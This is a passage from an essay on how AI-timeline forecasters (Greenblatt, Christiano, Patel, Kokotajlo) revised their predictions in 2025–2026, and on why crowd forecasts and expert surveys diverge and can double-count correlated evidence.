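Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three to four times slower, so December 2026 would look like the March row. He estimated that in October 2025 AI had a 50% time horizon of 1.5 hours on an AI company's own engineering tasks. To reach two weeks, or 80 working hours, by June 2026, that horizon would have to double every six weeks. By his rough conversion, METR's trend implied about 8 hours by the end of 2026, or a doubling about every six months.

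He said he would move his dates slightly later if 2026 went as he expected, and earlier if progress was somewhat faster. If the June row came true, he would give full automation of AI research a 20% chance of arriving before May 2027, and his median for it would move to about the middle of 2029. His probability for powerful AI by early 2027 would rise from 6% to perhaps 15%.

These conditions are better than any that either camp has published, because they cover slow years as well as fast ones and quantify the most dramatic case. Their main weakness, as Greenblatt admitted, is that it is hard to measure how much faster engineers have become.

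The rise from 6% to 15% is oddly small. If powerful AI could arrive by early 2027 only after AI had met the June milestone, Bayes' rule would imply that he gave that milestone a 40% chance (0.06/0.15), which is far too high for someone who expected much slower progress. His numbers make sense if he thought that powerful AI arriving that soon would mostly come from a breakthrough after June, and he did write that it probably required a breakthrough.

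If Greenblatt gave the June milestone a 5% chance, missing it would lower his 6% only to about 5.5%. A miss would count much more against Anthropic's prediction than against Greenblatt's, at least if the company expected steady progress.

### Why he moved earlier in February

Greenblatt had mostly changed his mind by the end of February, as he explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). He raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

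A small part of that apparent change comes from the definition. The post's detailed forecasts use "parity", the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. He gave parity a 30% chance, and he gave perhaps 26% to full automation, in which firing the humans would slow research by only about 5%.

Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had beaten Greenblatt's expectations, and then Opus 4.6 beat them again. He had also seen AIs do software projects that would take people months or years, such as a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. When he set AI to work on two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labor, it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work.

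AI can do this when it can easily check its own work. It writes tests, changes the program, runs the tests and fixes whatever fails. A bad decision usually does little lasting damage, because the AI can keep going until the tests pass. When he instead gave it an AI research problem that depended on finding good ideas, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress.

Greenblatt said he had underestimated how much longer AI's 50% time horizon is on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tests. He had expected it to be about 4 times as long, and now thought the factor was around 20, or possibly well over 100. If METR's tests gave a horizon of 10 hours, for example, a factor of 4 would mean one working week, a factor of 20 five weeks, and a factor of 100 half a year.

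This makes his own test hard to score. His timeline had AI doing massive, easily checked projects in October or November 2026, and AI was arguably doing them by March, more than six months ahead of a schedule he had called very unlikely. He didn't conclude that powerful AI was nearly here, because AI wasn't also ahead of schedule on the timeline's other milestones. Its judgement was improving more slowly than its other abilities, and it still did worse on AI companies' internal tasks than on METR's.

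He published the error and moved his forecast in the direction he had promised for a fast year, though a critic could say that he explained away a milestone once AI had reached it. His new median for parity was early 2031, sensibly later than the mid-2029 date he had reserved for if the whole timeline was on track. He hadn't said how far he would move in an in-between case like this one, so readers can check only the direction.

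He also warned that his numbers were unstable. In the week before he finished the post, he had moved them moderately later just from thinking more. Cotra's median for a comparable milestone was early 2030, about a year earlier than his, and a gap of that size may mean very little.

In the post, Greenblatt warned that the gap between his median dates for two milestones overstates the wait he expects between them. His medians for parity and TED-AI were about three and a half years apart, but he expected the wait to be only about 1.75 years if parity came before 2035. The medians are further apart because each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and those chances accumulate.

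METR's November report suggests that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by about 70% in October 2026. In Redwood Research's earlier post, he had guessed that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about that much. If so, Anthropic's engineers would have been working about ten times as fast, which is twice the speedup that the September row of his timeline required.

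Even so, the timeline may not have been on track. The Indian Express reports that people still controlled the research and mostly used AI as an assistant, which is far from what the December row describes. AI may have helped with much more than engineering, or engineering may matter more to progress than Greenblatt assumed. Either way, AI had again sped up progress more than he expected, since by thezvi's account he had expected a speedup of at most 1.3 times that year.

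### Christiano and Patel

Christiano's change is the largest. When Patel interviewed him in 2023, he gave timelines of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. When he returned to the podcast in November 2026, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year" if nobody slows development. Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026).

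A 15% chance by 2030, spread evenly over the years, is a little over 2% a year. A one-third chance in a single year is about 14 times that. This is a large revision under any reasonable adjustment, though the comparison is rough because the two forecasts may not describe quite the same event and few people would spread the probability evenly.

Christiano gave two reasons, both from the previous two months. AI had done better than he expected at research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and METR had reported on Anthropic a few days earlier. He doesn't seem to have said in advance that either would change his mind. He also said that AI had been moving much faster than he anticipated even a year before, "without any recent data points". So he had probably shortened his timelines well before November, and without a forecast from 2025 nobody can tell how much of the change came from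 METR's report.

He thought there was more than a 10% chance of losing control of AI within the next year. If only a superintelligence could take control, and there was a one-in-three chance of one arriving that year, then he must have thought it more than 30% likely to take control once it existed. His two reasons were about how quickly AI might arrive, so they could have raised his estimate of the risk for the coming year without making him any more pessimistic about alignment.

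Patel (2025) had come closer to stating a condition in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He was bearish about the short term because AI companies were spending heavily to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, that people pick up at work. He argued that either models would soon learn on the job too, which would make this training pointless, or they wouldn't, "which means AGI is not imminent".

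This is nearly the same as Kokotajlo's condition about continual learning, and it has the same weakness, because Patel didn't say how well a model would have to learn or by when. He also disagreed with people who expected the companies to build an automated AI researcher first and let it work out how to make AI learn from experience. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people had failed to solve for so long.

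Patel revised his timelines in November, and thezvi presents that as one of many reactions to METR's report. The report was about the speed of research at Anthropic and didn't show that models could learn on the job. But it indirectly weakened his argument, because AI without that ability already seemed to be contributing a great deal to AI research. That is a good reason to shorten timelines, but not the one he had given beforehand. He still had doubts, and in the interview with Christiano they discussed why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

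Some sceptics changed their minds without saying why. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a post attacking the way AI 2027's supporters extrapolated METR's trend, now has a note near the top that reads "EDIT 2026: It looks like I was wrong!" The author deserves credit for leaving the old argument up, but the note gives no reason and no new forecast, so readers learn very little about which evidence was persuasive.

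### Why the crowds and surveys disagree

Metaculus has long asked when the first "weakly general AI" will arrive. The median answer moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. This conflicts less than it seems to with the shorter timelines that Greenblatt adopted in February and AI 2027 in April.

Comparing only a forecaster's first and last estimates can hide larger changes in between. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was the end of 2029 in August 2025, December 2030 in January 2026, and roughly the middle of 2029 after the April update. The first and last estimates are about six months apart, but the median moved about a year later and then about a year and a half earlier. A median also moves later simply because time passes without AGI arriving.

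The Metaculus question also requires a single system to pass a fixed list of tests, including the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and a Turing test like the one used for the old Loebner Prize. AI companies have little commercial reason to attempt either. So a forecaster who becomes more impressed with AI's coding could still move the date later if they come to doubt that anyone will run the tests soon.

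A crowd's median can also move because its membership changes. Suppose five people forecast 2029, 2031, 2034, 2040 and 2050. The median is 2034. If the two with the earliest dates leave, the median moves to 2040, though nobody has changed their mind. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which keeps its median up to date but makes it depend more on who happened to visit recently.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of this by surveying a panel of experts in waves. The panel's median can't change between waves, whatever happens. The panel's dates for AGI are also conditional medians, which cover only the futures in which AGI arrives before some cut-off, and these can move in a misleading direction.

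| | AGI by the end of 2040 | 2041–2100 | Later or never | Median if AGI arrives by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 40% | 10% | 50% | Before 2040 |
| Second wave | 45% | 45% | 10% | End of 2040 |

In the second wave, the panel considered AGI by 2040 more likely than it had in the first, and AGI by 2100 much more likely. Yet its median date, conditional on AGI arriving, moved later, because people who used to say "never" now say "late this century". Kokotajlo's medians aren't conditional on AGI arriving, so comparing the panel with him requires both its conditional date and its probability that AGI arrives at all.

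AI has already progressed faster than some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts predicted. This is weak evidence that its dates for AGI are also too late. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to do very well on benchmarks, but they still think strong AGI is a long way off. An expert can badly underestimate next year's benchmark scores and still be right about how much those scores matter.

The survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026 has the longest lag. AI researchers answered it in December 2024, before AI 2027 came out and almost two years before METR's report on Anthropic. Its dates are best compared with what other forecasters thought then, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027 and Lifland had just moved his to 2032. Comparing the survey's dates with the forecasts of November 2026 wouldn't show that most researchers were unmoved by the news.

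Answers to these surveys also depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 edition, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two answers should be close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The 69-year gap is much larger than any revision by the AI 2027 team, so it is hard to learn much about short timelines from such surveys.

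### How many opinions are there?

The individual forecasters agree with one another more than the crowds do, but they also read and consult one another. Greenblatt thanked Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra for comments on his post about Anthropic, and he built its timeline by compressing the one in AI 2027. Kokotajlo had moved his median in August 2025 after talking to Greenblatt. A year later, he partly deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland on how fast coding uplift was growing.

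Agreement reached in this way adds little new evidence, and readers may not notice how it came about. When Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022, she attributed the change largely to more thinking and conversations rather than to events.

In November, readers could have counted the same evidence several times. According to thezvi, the AI Futures Project called METR's report the "single biggest source" for its revision. Christiano named the report as one of his two reasons, and Patel also revised after it came out.

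Suppose a reader thinks the fast and slow views of AI are equally likely, and that the results in METR's report were three times as likely under the fast view as under the slow one. The report should raise the reader's odds on the fast view to 3 to 1, or 75%. If the reader then counts each of the three revisions as new evidence as strong as the report, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1, or about 99%, and nearly all of the increase from 75% is a mistake.

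Christiano also cited AI's results in mathematics and computer science, which METR's report doesn't cover. If those results are worth a factor of 1.5, the odds should be 4.5 to 1, or 82%. The forecasters' reactions also show how people who know the subject well interpret METR's findings, which helps readers who can't judge the findings themselves. Even taken together, this evidence supports a probability well below 99%.

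80,000 Hours wrote that the report had changed the minds of experts who thought recursive self-improvement was further off. Two weeks after the report, Croxton (2026) wrote in Defense One, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. The number of experts behind a headline like that is weaker evidence if many of them would not have said the same without METR.

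Statisticians have a simple formula for this problem. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then their average is only as good as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, the six authors of the AI Futures Project's November update would be worth 1.7 independent forecasters. Adding Greenblatt, Christiano, Patel and a hundred more people with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but people who share drafts, models and a main source of evidence probably have a high one.

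A forecaster who works from different data can therefore add more evidence than several who agree. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google and little or nothing from Anthropic. He may be wrong about where AI is going, but he isn't repeating METR. If OpenAI's and Google's own records began to show the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, they would support a date in 2027 much more strongly than agreement from another forecaster who had read the same report.
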